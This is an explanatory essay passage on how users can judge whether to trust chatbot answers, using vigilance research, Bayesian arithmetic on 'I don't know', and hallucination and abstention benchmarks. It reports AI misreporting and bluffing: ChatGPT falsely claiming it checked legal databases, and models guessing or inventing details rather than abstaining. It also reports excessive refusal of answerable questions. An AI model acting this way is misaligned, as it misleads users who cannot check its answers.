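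Goldman considers track records perhaps the best evidence of all. He argues that laypeople can use them, even though someone who can't judge an expert's present answer would seem equally unable to judge her earlier ones. A statement can be esoteric (only specialists can check it) at one time and exoteric (anyone can check it) at another. In 2001 only specialists could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a car owner who could never have diagnosed a fault can tell that the engine runs again after the repair. Such successes are impressive because there were so many ways to be wrong. Once laypeople have identified a few experts this way, they can reasonably extend some trust to the people those experts trained or recommend.

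A programmer who runs a chatbot's code gets this kind of evidence every day, but the man gets very little. If he takes both tablets and feels fine, he may just have been lucky, because a dangerous combination does not harm everyone who takes it. His question also has only two likely answers, so a chatbot could often get it right by guessing.

He could instead ask the chatbot about things he already knows, and trust it on the rest if it does well. Magnus points out that this works with ordinary sources because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ran out exactly where the questioner's did. With a chatbot it may be less of a coincidence. A layperson mostly knows medical facts that thousands of people have written about, and a language model is most likely to get those right, so the man's test questions would all be easy ones.

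Magnus also found that ChatGPT's answers depended on the order of his questions. When he began a conversation by asking about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, it replied that it had no information, which was sensible because only a handful of papers use the name. When he first asked about a related and much-discussed argument, ChatGPT often answered that question well, but then, instead of saying it had no information about the thesis, it wrote several paragraphs, many of them terrible.

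Companies also keep changing their chatbots, so a chatbot with a track record from spring may be a somewhat different system by autumn. Researchers can test a particular version on thousands of questions, which no single user could do.

### How watchful people are

Goldman's list describes evidence that people could use, while *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) is about what people actually do. It proposes that humans evolved mental mechanisms, together called epistemic vigilance, that guard against misinformation from others. The paper compares this vigilance to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust one another not to collide but still watch everyone's path a little, and watch more closely when someone looks drunk or aggressive. People can therefore be vigilant and still trust others, though not blindly.

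People guard against being misled partly by judging a source's competence and good will. Even three-year-olds prefer informants who have been right before. Adults also make quick judgements from appearance. In one experiment, people who saw strangers' faces for a tenth of a second largely agreed about their trustworthiness with people who could look as long as they liked. People are poor at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour, even with training.

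Vigilance also applies to the content of a message. Understanding a statement brings related beliefs to mind, and if the statement conflicts with one of them, the hearer may doubt either the belief or the speaker. A man who has read that his blood thinner interacts with many drugs may hesitate when told that another drug is safe to take with it, but if he had read nothing about it, he would have no belief that conflicted with the answer.

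Hugo Mercier and his colleagues are fairly optimistic about how well people judge whom to trust. They reason that people would not communicate so much, despite the risk of deception, unless they could calibrate their trust well enough to benefit on average. They also reject the view that people believe whatever they hear by default. In experiments that seemed to support that view, participants read made-up statements about Hopi words and, when distracted, tended to remember false ones as true. The effect disappeared when later experimenters used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father".

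The philosopher Kourken Michaelian questioned the basic tenets of this account. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, replied that speakers are honest largely because hearers are vigilant. Another doubt arises because people sometimes drop their guard altogether. Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* discusses a community of believers that did not welcome dissenters, and asks how people with normal vigilance become reckless. Recent findings are mixed. According to the research review in *Under the Influence* (2026), one group found that people weigh advice much as an ideal reasoner would if that reasoner considered the adviser's motives, while another found that listeners are vulnerable to speakers who anticipate what they will infer beyond what is said.

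Even if Mercier and his colleagues are right about conversation between people, the habits that work there on average may not work with chatbots. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) argues that a language model gives readers no real source to assess. Without a speaker's reputation or a chain of testimony to examine, they imagine a source and judge that instead. This overlooks the company's reputation and the model's test results, though neither helps much in judging one sentence about one pair of drugs. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) hypothesises that the features that make chatbots useful also let their answers escape scrutiny. Liao and Sundar's finding about conversational style is consistent with this, but it comes from a narrow test, a single question to a health assistant.

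People can also trust a chatbot for reasons unrelated to the chatbot itself. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) describes how people who find human advisers biased or unreliable may turn to AI because it seems more neutral. If the man had fallen out with his doctor, he might believe the chatbot more readily, though its answer would be no better.

One proposal is that users need only be ready to suspend their trust when signs of malfunction appear. *Caveat usor* (2023) defines vigilance towards AI this way and distinguishes it from actively searching for such signs. That may be enough for a machine whose faults are visible, but a false answer in a clear, helpful paragraph shows the user no sign of malfunction.

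### Confidence marks and source labels

Designers have tried adding better signs of reliability to the screen. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) studied these signs, which it calls factuality indicators, in three steps. The first was a set of interviews with eight AI users. All of them wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what "85% confident" would mean. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she would not need to.

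The researchers then surveyed 1,000 American users. About 95% said they checked answers some of the time, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did. They most often looked for more information online or reviewed the sources the chatbot gave. One of the least common checks was asking the chatbot how confident it was.

In the experiment, 5,151 people each saw a picture of one chatbot conversation about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The chatbot's answer was either right or wrong. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Depending on the group, the answer came with a high or low confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, source icons with confident or doubtful wording, or nothing extra.

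Before they learned which answers were right, participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, rating their accuracy at 3.78 and 3.63 respectively on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. Among those who saw a confidence indicator, high confidence raised the rating from 3.62 to 3.77. This was about as large as the difference between right and wrong answers, although the experimenters had assigned high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike. Simple confidence labels and source icons earned slightly more trust than percentages did. People trusted medical answers least, whichever indicator they saw.

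Warren and colleagues then told everyone whether the answer had been correct. The type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference to trust, while the gap in trust between right and wrong answers became very large. Trust fell especially sharply when a wrong answer had been marked as high confidence. One user had predicted in an interview that they would be "very mad" about a confident error.

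The fading of the effect helps the man little, because nobody will tell him the right answer before his first tablet is due. He has to act on the kind of first impression that the labels shifted. However, participants saw only a single picture and could not open the sources or learn over many questions whether high confidence usually meant a right answer. The experiment therefore does not show how people would treat an indicator that had proved accurate for months.

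### Checking in real conversations

People may not behave as they report in surveys. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 489,283 chatbot answers from two collections of real conversations, along with the user's next message after each answer. In about 369,000 cases, the user was replying to something checkable. Users asked for support for the answer or disputed it in 28.7% of these cases and carried on in the rest. The records do not show whether users opened a link or looked elsewhere, so the rate of checking is probably higher.

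The answers appealed to research, experts or another outside authority 31.9% of the time, but only 1.33% contained a written-out web address. Biswas and Lin detected the appeals by searching for set phrases, and a small check found that about a third of the matches were wrong. The released records also leave out some links that users would have seen. Even so, whether an answer appealed to authority was almost uncorrelated with whether it contained an address, so a phrase like "studies show" was a poor guide to whether there was a study to look at.

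Users questioned answers much more in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five checkable exchanges, users questioned 70% or more of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help than when they wanted help with writing. That may be because users can see at once that the advice was wrong when a command fails.

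The easiest check is to ask the chatbot, "Are you sure?" Magnus recounts that in 2023 a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had given him were real. It replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it had no way of consulting. The cases did not exist, and a judge fined the lawyer and a colleague.

### Ranking the signs

A sign helps a user only if unreliable sources have trouble producing it. The table ranks the signs from easiest to hardest for those sources to produce.

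| Sign | What a source that is often wrong would need |
|---|---|
| Fluent, friendly or expert-sounding wording | Ordinary skill with language |
| Remarks such as "I have checked this", "experts agree" or an occasional "I don't know" | A few more words |
| No visible interest in the answer | A hidden interest, or none at all, since a disinterested source can still be ignorant |
| Agreement from similar chatbots | Training text with the same mistake in it |
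| Arguments that survive an opponent's objections | A reply to each objection and an opponent who misses the real errors |
| A good exam result | Right answers to the exam questions, perhaps after practice on similar ones |
| A document that the user has opened and found to support the answer | A real document that makes the same mistake |
| Agreement from a source that reached its answer independently | The same mistake by coincidence |
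| A long record of right answers to similar questions, which others have checked | Extraordinary luck |

The order in the middle is debatable. An exam result would be much weaker evidence if the developer had trained the chatbot on the exam questions, and a link that nobody opens belongs near the top with the other remarks. The signs near the bottom also take the most work to obtain, which may be why people so often settle for the ones near the top.

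The Connors Institute's popular guide *Spotting Real Expertise* lists saying "I don't know" among the signs of a real expert. The table puts an occasional "I don't know" near the top because any source can say it now and then. Saying it only on the questions the source would otherwise get wrong is much harder.

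## Calculating how far to believe an answer

If a source said "I don't know" exactly when it would otherwise have been wrong, all its answers would be right. Real sources sometimes guess instead. Simple arithmetic shows how much this guessing lowers the value of their answers, and how much the man with the tablets should change his belief in the next answer because he remembers an "I don't know".

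### How often a source's answers are right

Suppose people ask a source many questions, and it knows the answers to a share k of them. A chatbot "knows" an answer here if it reliably produces the right one. The source guesses on a share g of the remaining questions, with a chance r of being right each time, and says "I don't know" to the rest.

Suppose a source knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions, and its guesses are right one time in ten. If it guesses on all the other 400, it gets 40 of them right, so 640 of its 1,000 answers are right, or 64%. If it guesses on only 40 of the 400 and leaves the rest unanswered, it gets 4 of them right, so 604 of its 640 answers are right, or 94%.

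The same steps with letters instead of numbers give a formula for selective accuracy:

selective accuracy = (k + (1 − k)gr) / (k + (1 − k)g)

The numerator counts right answers, including both those the source knew and its lucky guesses. The denominator counts all answers, so it is also the source's coverage. In the example, the source that rarely guesses gives 36 fewer right answers than the one that always guesses, but also 324 fewer wrong ones.

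The table shows selective accuracy for sources that know more or less, again with guesses that are right one time in ten.

| Share of answers known | Always guesses when it doesn't know | Guesses half the time | Guesses one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 40% | 74% |
| 60% | 64% | 78% | 94% |
| 90% | 91% | 95% | 99% |

A source that knows 90% of the answers and never admits ignorance is more believable than one that knows 20% and nearly always admits when it doesn't know. If someone picked the second because it seemed more modest, about one in four of the answers it gave them would be wrong.

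The formula leaves out honest mistakes, where a source is wrong about something it had good reason to think it knew. Suppose one in ten of the answers a source thinks it knows are wrong. For the 60% source that guesses one time in ten, selective accuracy then falls from 94% to 85%. Even if it stopped guessing, it could not get above 90%, because it would not know which answers to withhold.

The formula also assumes that the source says "I don't know" only when it doesn't know, and not at random.

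### What one "I don't know" does to belief in the next answer

The man doesn't know how much his chatbot knows or how often it guesses, so he has to infer both from what it does. He can do this with Bayes' rule. He starts with the odds of one possibility against another, then multiplies them by how many times more likely the evidence would be under the first than under the second.

Suppose first that he is unsure how often the chatbot guesses when it doesn't know the answer. He is sure that it knows 60% of the answers and that its guesses are right one time in ten. He thinks it is equally likely to be careful, guessing at 10% of the answers it doesn't know, or a bluffer, guessing at 95% of them.

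| | Careful source | Bluffer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it answers, out of 1,000 | 640 | 980 |
| Right answers among them | 604 | 638 |
| Selective accuracy | 94% | 65% |
| Times it says "I don't know" | 360 | 20 |

Someone who has not yet heard a source say "I don't know" should be 77% confident in its answer. If he put 1,000 questions to each kind of source, he would get 1,620 answers, of which 1,242 would be right. The figure is a little below the midpoint of the two accuracy rates, 94% and 65%, because the bluffer answers more questions, so any given answer is slightly more likely to be a bluffer's.

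Then the chatbot says that it doesn't know about the tea. A careful source says this 18 times as often as a bluffer (360 times against 20), so the odds that the chatbot is a careful source rise from even to 18 to 1. His belief in its next answer rises to 92%.

Now suppose instead that he is sure the chatbot is careful but unsure how much it knows. He thinks it equally likely to know 80% of the answers or only 20%. Out of 1,000 questions, it would answer 820 in the first case, 802 of them correctly, and 280 in the second, 208 of them correctly. Across both cases, 1,010 of the 1,100 answers are right, so he should start out 92% confident in any answer it gives.

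The better-informed source says "I don't know" to 180 questions and the worse-informed one to 720. When the listener hears "I don't know", the odds become 4 to 1 that the source is the worse-informed one, and his belief in its next answer falls to 84%.

So when a source admits ignorance, its other answers become more believable to a hearer who doubts its honesty and less believable to one who doubts its competence. More generally, the admission makes them more believable if the sources most likely to admit ignorance are also those whose answers are most often right.

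If the man starts out unsure whether the chatbot is careful or a bluffer, and it answers ten questions without once saying "I don't know", he can be almost certain that it is a bluffer, even if he has not caught it in a mistake. His belief in the eleventh answer should therefore fall from 77% to 65%.

### When both honesty and competence are in doubt

Most users are probably unsure both how much a source knows and whether it bluffs. Suppose a user thinks a source is equally likely to know 80% or 20% of the answers and, in either case, equally likely to be careful or a bluffer. That user should start out 69% confident in any answer the source gives.

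The first "I don't know" raises this to 79%, because it almost rules out the bluffers. A second lowers it to 77% and a third to 75%. By then he hardly needs more evidence that the source is careful, but each further admission makes it more likely that the source knows little. With different starting numbers, the decline would begin earlier or later. Still, the calculation explains how one admission can make a new acquaintance seem trustworthy, while a fifth in a row makes people look for someone else to ask.

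The effect of an "I don't know" also depends on the question. If the man had asked something he knew nobody could answer, the admission would not have been evidence against the chatbot's competence, because well-informed and badly informed sources would be equally ignorant. It would still have been strong evidence that the chatbot was not a bluffer, and his belief would have risen from 69% to 89%. (Researchers also put unanswerable questions to language models, for much the same reason.) If he had asked whether aspirin affects clotting, which anyone with medical training knows, an "I don't know" would have been a very bad sign.

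The question about the tea falls somewhere between these extremes. If few people have studied how that herb affects clotting, a good source might well not know, and the man's hopeful reading of the reply is close to correct, but if the effect is in every pharmacy handbook, his gloomy reading is better.

His third reading, that the tea has no bearing on the tablets, is right if "I don't know" comes from something other than ignorance. Suppose he doesn't know which of two sources he is using. One is the careful source, which says "I don't know" to 36% of questions because it lacks the answer. The other is a chatbot that says it to 36% of questions at random and guesses at everything else it doesn't know. He should be 79% confident in an answer, and hearing "I don't know" shouldn't change that, since both sources say it equally often. A chatbot trained to say it doesn't know whenever a herb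 comes up poses the same problem.

### Bayesian models of source reliability

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann studied problems of this kind in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). Bayesians treat degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them using Bayes' rule. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a hearer gets a report that a claim is true but doesn't know whether the source is reliable. A reliable source reports the claim only if it is true. An unreliable source is equally likely to report the claim whether it is true or not.

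Let h be the hearer's initial probability that the claim is true, ρ the initial probability that the source is reliable, and a the probability that an unreliable source reports the claim. After the report,

probability that the claim is true = h(ρ + a(1 − ρ)) / (hρ + a(1 − ρ))

probability that the source is reliable = hρ / (hρ + a(1 − ρ))

In this model, an answer changes how far a hearer believes both the claim and its source. Suppose the man gives the claim that his two drugs are safe together a 70% chance of being true, gives the chatbot a 50% chance of being reliable, and assumes that an unreliable chatbot would say "safe" half the time. If the chatbot says "safe", his belief in the claim rises to 88%, and his belief that the chatbot is reliable rises to 58%. If he had given the claim only a 20% chance, the same answer would raise his belief in the claim to 43% but lower his belief in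 the chatbot's reliability to 29%.

An "I don't know" makes no claim about the drugs, so the hearer can't judge it by how plausible it sounds. To learn from it, the hearer needs to know which sources tend to say it, and one variable for reliability isn't enough to describe that. A source can be unreliable in at least two ways, by knowing little or by guessing a lot, which is why an "I don't know" can raise belief in one case and lower it in another. If sources were simply reliable or unreliable, it would always be evidence for whichever kind said it more often.

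The sizes of these changes depend on the starting numbers, which are invented, and no real user has exact odds between four kinds of chatbot. So nobody should read much into the difference between 77% and 79%. To work out the direction of a change, the man needs only a view about which sort of source would be more likely to have said "I don't know", and whether that sort gives better answers. To estimate the size, he would do better to start from tests that measure how much a chatbot knows and how often it guesses.

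### A test that counts wrong answers separately

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, released such a test in November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; law; health; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then filtered and revised them. For example, one question asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, and the agent limited it to Privy Council cases decided in 2020 so that only one answer would be right. It removed a question about the exact date the documentation for the Python programming language was last modified, because that tested knowledge of the source rather than the subject.

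The questions are meant to be answerable only by an expert, and each has a short, exact answer, such as a name, a date or a number. The models have no documents or web search. They are told that abstaining is better than being wrong and that they should answer only if they are confident.

A second language model then sorts each reply into one of four classes. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it lacks the decimal, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the first model replies that it isn't certain without checking a source, the reply counts as not attempted.

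Let c, p and i stand for the numbers of correct, partially correct and incorrect answers, and a for the number of abstentions. The test has three main measures:

- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a), the share of all questions answered correctly;
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a), wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly;
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a), which Artificial Analysis now calls the net score.

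The net score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, and an abstention counts as zero, which gives developers a reason to train models not to guess wildly. A model that abstained from every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, though no model they tested attempted fewer than 42% of the questions.

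A "hallucination rate" of 81% means that, of the questions a model failed to get right, it gave a wrong answer to 81% and abstained or was partly right on the rest. The name is easy to misread as the share of all the model's answers that are wrong. When guesses seldom succeed, the rate is close to g in the formula above, the share of unknown questions on which a source guesses.

A person looking at an answer wants to know something else, namely how likely it is to be right. That is selective accuracy, and the published figures are enough to estimate it. The share of all questions answered wrongly is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share not answered correctly. Leaving out the partially correct answers,

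selective accuracy = accuracy / (accuracy + hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy))

### The first results

At launch, all but three of the 36 models gave more wrong answers than right ones. The table gives the figures for three well-known models. The accuracies and hallucination rates come from Jackson and colleagues, except the hallucination rate for Claude 4.1 Opus, which comes from the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The last column follows from the formula.

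| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 44% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 54% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 42% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, responded "I don't know" to more than half of these questions, while OpenAI's GPT-5 did so for few of them. But when Haiku did answer, it was right no more often than GPT-5. Out of 100 questions, Haiku gave about 16 right answers and 22 wrong ones, while GPT-5 gave 39 right and 49 wrong.

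The small difference between GPT-5's 44% and Haiku's 42% depends on the data and counting method used. The launch announcement gives Haiku's hallucination rate as both 28% and 26%, and with 28% its selective accuracy would be 40%. Counting partially correct answers as attempts would lower both models' selective accuracy. Since every model attempted at least 42% of the questions, Haiku's could then be no more than about 38%, while GPT-5's would be at least 39%. Under any of these calculations, frequent abstention alone did not make Haiku's answers more credible than GPT-5's.

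Haiku's restraint helped, because it would otherwise have given far more wrong answers, but not enough to make up for how few questions it could answer correctly. Comparing GPT-5 with Claude 4.1 Opus comes closer to isolating the effect of restraint, because the two had similar accuracy. Opus guessed much less, and its selective accuracy was ten percentage points higher.

As a rough estimate, if one in ten of GPT-5's guesses was right, it knew about a third of the answers. If it had guessed as rarely as Haiku did, about 68% of the answers it gave would have been right, instead of 44%. This assumes it would have abstained only on questions it didn't know, which are hard for a model to identify.

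Jackson and colleagues also found that models with high scores on a broad index of other tests could still do badly on this one. Llama 3.1 405B, by then an older model, scored better than several newer and more capable ones because it guessed less. No model led in every field. Claude 4.1 Opus came first in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and the sciences. The man with the tablets should therefore give more weight to a chatbot's figures for health than to its average.

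### The results a year later

By the autumn of 2026, models answered many more questions correctly, and some also guessed much less. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points below that of its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Google's next large model, Gemini 4 Argon, reached a rate of 15% in September. Its accuracy was 50%, 5 points below that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Part of that drop may come from guessing less, since some guesses turn out to be correct.

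In the same round of results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an accuracy of 63% and a hallucination rate of 51%. The two models' net scores were almost equal, 42 for Argon and 43 for Astra, but Argon's answers were more believable. Out of 100 questions, Argon gave about 50 right answers and between 7 and 8 wrong ones, a selective accuracy of 87%. Astra gave 63 right and 19 wrong, or 77%. Roughly speaking, Astra answered 24 more questions than Argon and got 13 more right, so for someone who couldn't check them, its extra answers were little more reliable than a coin toss.

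Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1 in October. It removed questions that had become too easy or that it had already published, corrected ambiguous ones and added new ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The new version has 3,000 questions, and models score 2 points lower on it on average. Figures from the two versions are therefore not strictly comparable, though they are close for most models.

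Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum setting, has the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67) in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. A year earlier the best net score was 4.8. The difference between 79 and 67 means that Fable answers 12 questions in 100 wrongly. Of its 91 answers that are plainly right or wrong, 79 are right, so its selective accuracy is 87%.

Fable still guesses a good deal. Of the 21 questions in 100 that it fails to get right, it answers about 12 wrongly, a hallucination rate of about 57%. That is higher than Claude 4.1 Opus's rate in 2025, but Fable's answers are much more believable because it knows far more, so it has to guess less often.

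Argon's hallucination rate on version 1.1 is 4%, and its accuracy can't have been much above 50%. When Artificial Analysis introduced that version, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest net score of the models it had measured, at 48. Argon gave so few wrong answers that it would have beaten that score if it had got more than about half the questions right. Its selective accuracy would be 96% at an accuracy of 50%, and 94% at an accuracy of 40%. Argon's answers would be right more often than Fable's at any accuracy above about 21%.

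| Model | Version of the test | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | Original | 63% | 51% | 77% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | Original | 50% | 15% | 87% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1.1 | 79% | About 57% | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 1.1 | At most about 50% | 4% | About 94–96% if accuracy is 40–50% |

Argon shows that a model which often abstains can give more credible answers than a model that knows much more. Haiku could not show this because, unlike Argon, it does not know a good share of the answers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked a later Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, first on the test in late October, before Fable 5.2 overtook it. At its medium setting, Carbon also has a hallucination rate of 4%.

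A model can have a low hallucination rate even if most of its answers are wrong. The third-lowest rate on version 1.1, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. If such a model got 5% of the questions right, it would get nearly 8% wrong, so only about 40% of its answers would be right. A buyer who compared only hallucination rates might choose it over Fable.

### Using the figures for a single question

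Which model is the better adviser depends on whether the user can check its answers. A programmer who will run the code anyway finds out quickly if a guess was wrong, and may prefer Fable, which leaves few questions unanswered. The man with the tablets can't check, and on questions as hard as those in the test, about one in eight of Fable's answers would be wrong, compared with about one in twenty of Argon's. But Argon would give him no answer about half the time, and he would then have to wait until the pharmacy opened.

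The test differs from his situation in several ways. Its questions are harder than most questions people ask, so chatbots probably know more of the answers in everyday use. Its instructions tell the models to abstain when unsure, but a user who simply types a question does not. The models may also guess less when they can search the web. The test's answers are names and numbers that are hard to guess, whereas his question has only two likely answers.

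The results change if half of all guesses are right instead of one in ten. If the man doubts only whether the chatbot refrains from guessing, he should start out 87% confident in an answer. After one "I don't know", he should be 96% confident in the next answer. If he doubts only how much it knows, the admission should lower his confidence from 95.5% to 91%. Bluffers do better on such questions because many of their guesses are right.

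He still has to decide whether he is sure enough to act. Suppose that taking a dangerous combination would be 20 times as bad as waiting for the pharmacy when the combination was safe. He should then take the tablet tonight only if he is more than 20/21 (about 95%) sure that it is safe. If his doubt was about bluffing, remembering the admission would raise his confidence above that threshold, but if it was about knowledge, remembering it would lower his confidence from just above the threshold to below it. A bleed can be far more than 20 times as bad as a delayed dose. At a ratio of 100 to 1 he would need to be 99% sure, and none of these figures would be high enough to justify taking the tablet.

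If he knew from good tests how much his chatbot knew about medicines and how often it guessed, he would learn little from remembering one admission of ignorance, because the admission was only a clue to those two numbers. But even a score for health questions averages over anatomy, vaccines and hundreds of drugs. The chatbot might know very little about clotting without the score showing it, and its reply about the tea would still be slight evidence of that gap.

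## Testing whether "I don't know" tracks ignorance

An "I don't know" is a sign of ignorance only if the chatbot says it more often when it can't answer a question than when it can. The man with the tablets heard it only once, so he can't tell from that whether it does.

Suppose a chatbot knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions and guesses right on one in ten of the rest. It declines 360 of the 400 questions it doesn't know and 60 of the 600 it does. It answers the other 580 and gets 544 right, or 94%. Another chatbot knows just as much but declines 42% of each group. It also answers 580 questions but gets only about 371 right, or 64%, the same share it would get right if it answered everything. Both chatbots say "I don't know" 420 times, so a user who only counted admissions could not tell them apart.

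### False answers and excess abstention

A source can misjudge its own ignorance by answering a question it should have declined (a false answer) or by declining one it could have answered (excess abstention). It can easily avoid the first error by declining every question, or the second by answering every question. The hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience measures only false answers, so a low rate doesn't rule out excess abstention.

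Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) measured both in *HalluLens*, using 5,000 short questions that a language model had written from Wikipedia pages. They assumed that all the tested models had trained on Wikipedia, so they counted every abstention as an error. The table shows three of their 13 models.

| Model | Questions declined | Wrong, of the answers given | Right, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
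| Llama-3.1-405B | 57% | 27% | 32% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57% | 56% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 45% | 53% |

Llama-3.1-405B had the lowest error rate of the 13 models on the questions it answered, but it declined to answer 56.77% of the questions that were supposed to be answerable. Claude 3 Sonnet declined almost exactly as many, but its answers were wrong twice as often.

Some of Llama's abstentions were probably justified, because a model does not retain every fact in its training text. To find out how many, one would have to make it guess at the questions it declined and count the right answers.

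These models date from 2024. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (Sinha and McDonald, 2026) measured both errors in 13 models, most of them newer, though it tested reading rather than memory. Each model received a radiology report and a question, and had to quote the answer or mark the question as unanswerable. Physicians wrote the questions without seeing the reports, so 154 of the 614 had no answer in the text.

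| Model | Unanswerable questions it answered | Answerable questions it declined |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.7% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.3% | 10.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 13.0% | 15.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.2% | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26.0% | 13.0% |

Some models are better than others at telling which questions they can answer. DeepSeek V3.2 declined more answerable questions than Gemini 3 Flash and also gave more false answers. The difference between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks more like a trade of one error for the other, because Opus 5 declined fewer answerable questions but gave more false answers. With only 154 unanswerable questions, though, that difference in false answers could be chance.

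Sinha and McDonald also tried to make the models more careful by adding an example of an unanswerable question to the instructions. Twelve of the 13 then declined more of the answerable questions. Together the models withdrew 272 answers, about three-quarters of which had matched the correct passage reasonably well. They also gave 55 fewer false answers, but a single model accounted for most of that drop. A better method was to keep a model's answer only when enough other models had also answered the question, which cut false answers by 4 percentage points with no detectable loss in the overall score.

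Excess abstention can be much more common than in the table. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, declined 25.9% of questions even though its documents were sufficient, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5. But when documents contradicted each other, Claude Sonnet 4 detected the conflict every time and rightly abstained, while many other models relied on one document and ignored the rest.

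### Questions that nobody could answer

Researchers often test abstention with questions that have no answer, so that they don't need to find out what a model knows. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the largest collection of these. It has 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that are unanswerable. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some depend on personal opinion. Others leave out essential information. For example, an owner says that a vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

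Kirichenko and colleagues counted a reply as an abstention if it avoided a definite answer, such as by asking for the missing detail. None of the 20 models abstained reliably across the collection. They did nearly perfectly on one set of questions with unknown answers but almost never abstained on a medical set where details were missing. Making a model larger had almost no effect, but instructions that described when to abstain helped.

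Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention fell by an average of 24% in the reasoning models, even on mathematics and science, the subjects that their training concentrates on. When one of them had room for more steps, it solved more of the solvable problems but became no better, and sometimes worse, at declining the others. In their steps, the models often expressed doubt or made up the missing detail, then gave a definite answer anyway.

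These models are old, and later work suggests that reasoning itself may not be the cause. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small reasoning model on mathematics problems with a method that ranked a right answer above declining, and declining above a wrong answer. They then tested it on problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition. The model got 79.1% of the problems wrong when instructed always to attempt an answer, but only 8.9% wrong when instructed to be careful and avoid guessing, and it solved 3.1 percentage points fewer. If it answered nearly everything under the first instruction, about a fifth of its answers were right, compared with about two-thirds under the second.

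The restraint carried over to AbstentionBench, although the model had trained only on mathematics. Arora and colleagues scored the model with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and unnecessary abstentions. Its score rose from 0.472 to 0.677 as the instructions became more cautious, while a standard chat model of the same size scored 0.590. So training can teach a reasoning model to abstain selectively, though still far from perfectly.

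Researchers can also create unanswerable questions by inventing things to ask about. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) combines parts of real names into more than 62,000 terms and names, such as "levamisole dermatitis", that do not appear in a very large collection of text. Any description of such a condition must be made up.

The models did much better when a question left open whether the thing existed. Gemini 3.6 Flash failed to abstain 6.3% of the time when asked whether invented terms existed, but 41.6% of the time when asked what they meant. A user who misremembers a drug's name and asks what the drug does is asking the harder kind of question.

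Jung and Gonen found that models which abstained more often on invented terms also tended to abstain more often on rare real ones (a correlation of 0.78), which makes invented terms a useful stand-in for obscure facts. But some of the models that did best on invented terms also declined more questions about common things, so part of their success came from abstaining more in general. Specialised training didn't reliably help. A medical version of one model made up far fewer answers about invented medical terms than the general version did, while a medical version of another made up more.

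An answer that properly abstains can still mislead. Jung and Gonen read 64 such answers closely and found that 11 also contained a false claim about something related. One model, asked about an invented train crash, said it knew of no such event, then described a disruption at Atlanta's airport that hadn't happened.

### What leads a model to abstain

A chatbot could learn to say "I don't know" to questions that resemble the ones people decline to answer, even if it had no signal of what it knows. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tests whether abstention depends on something more like confidence.

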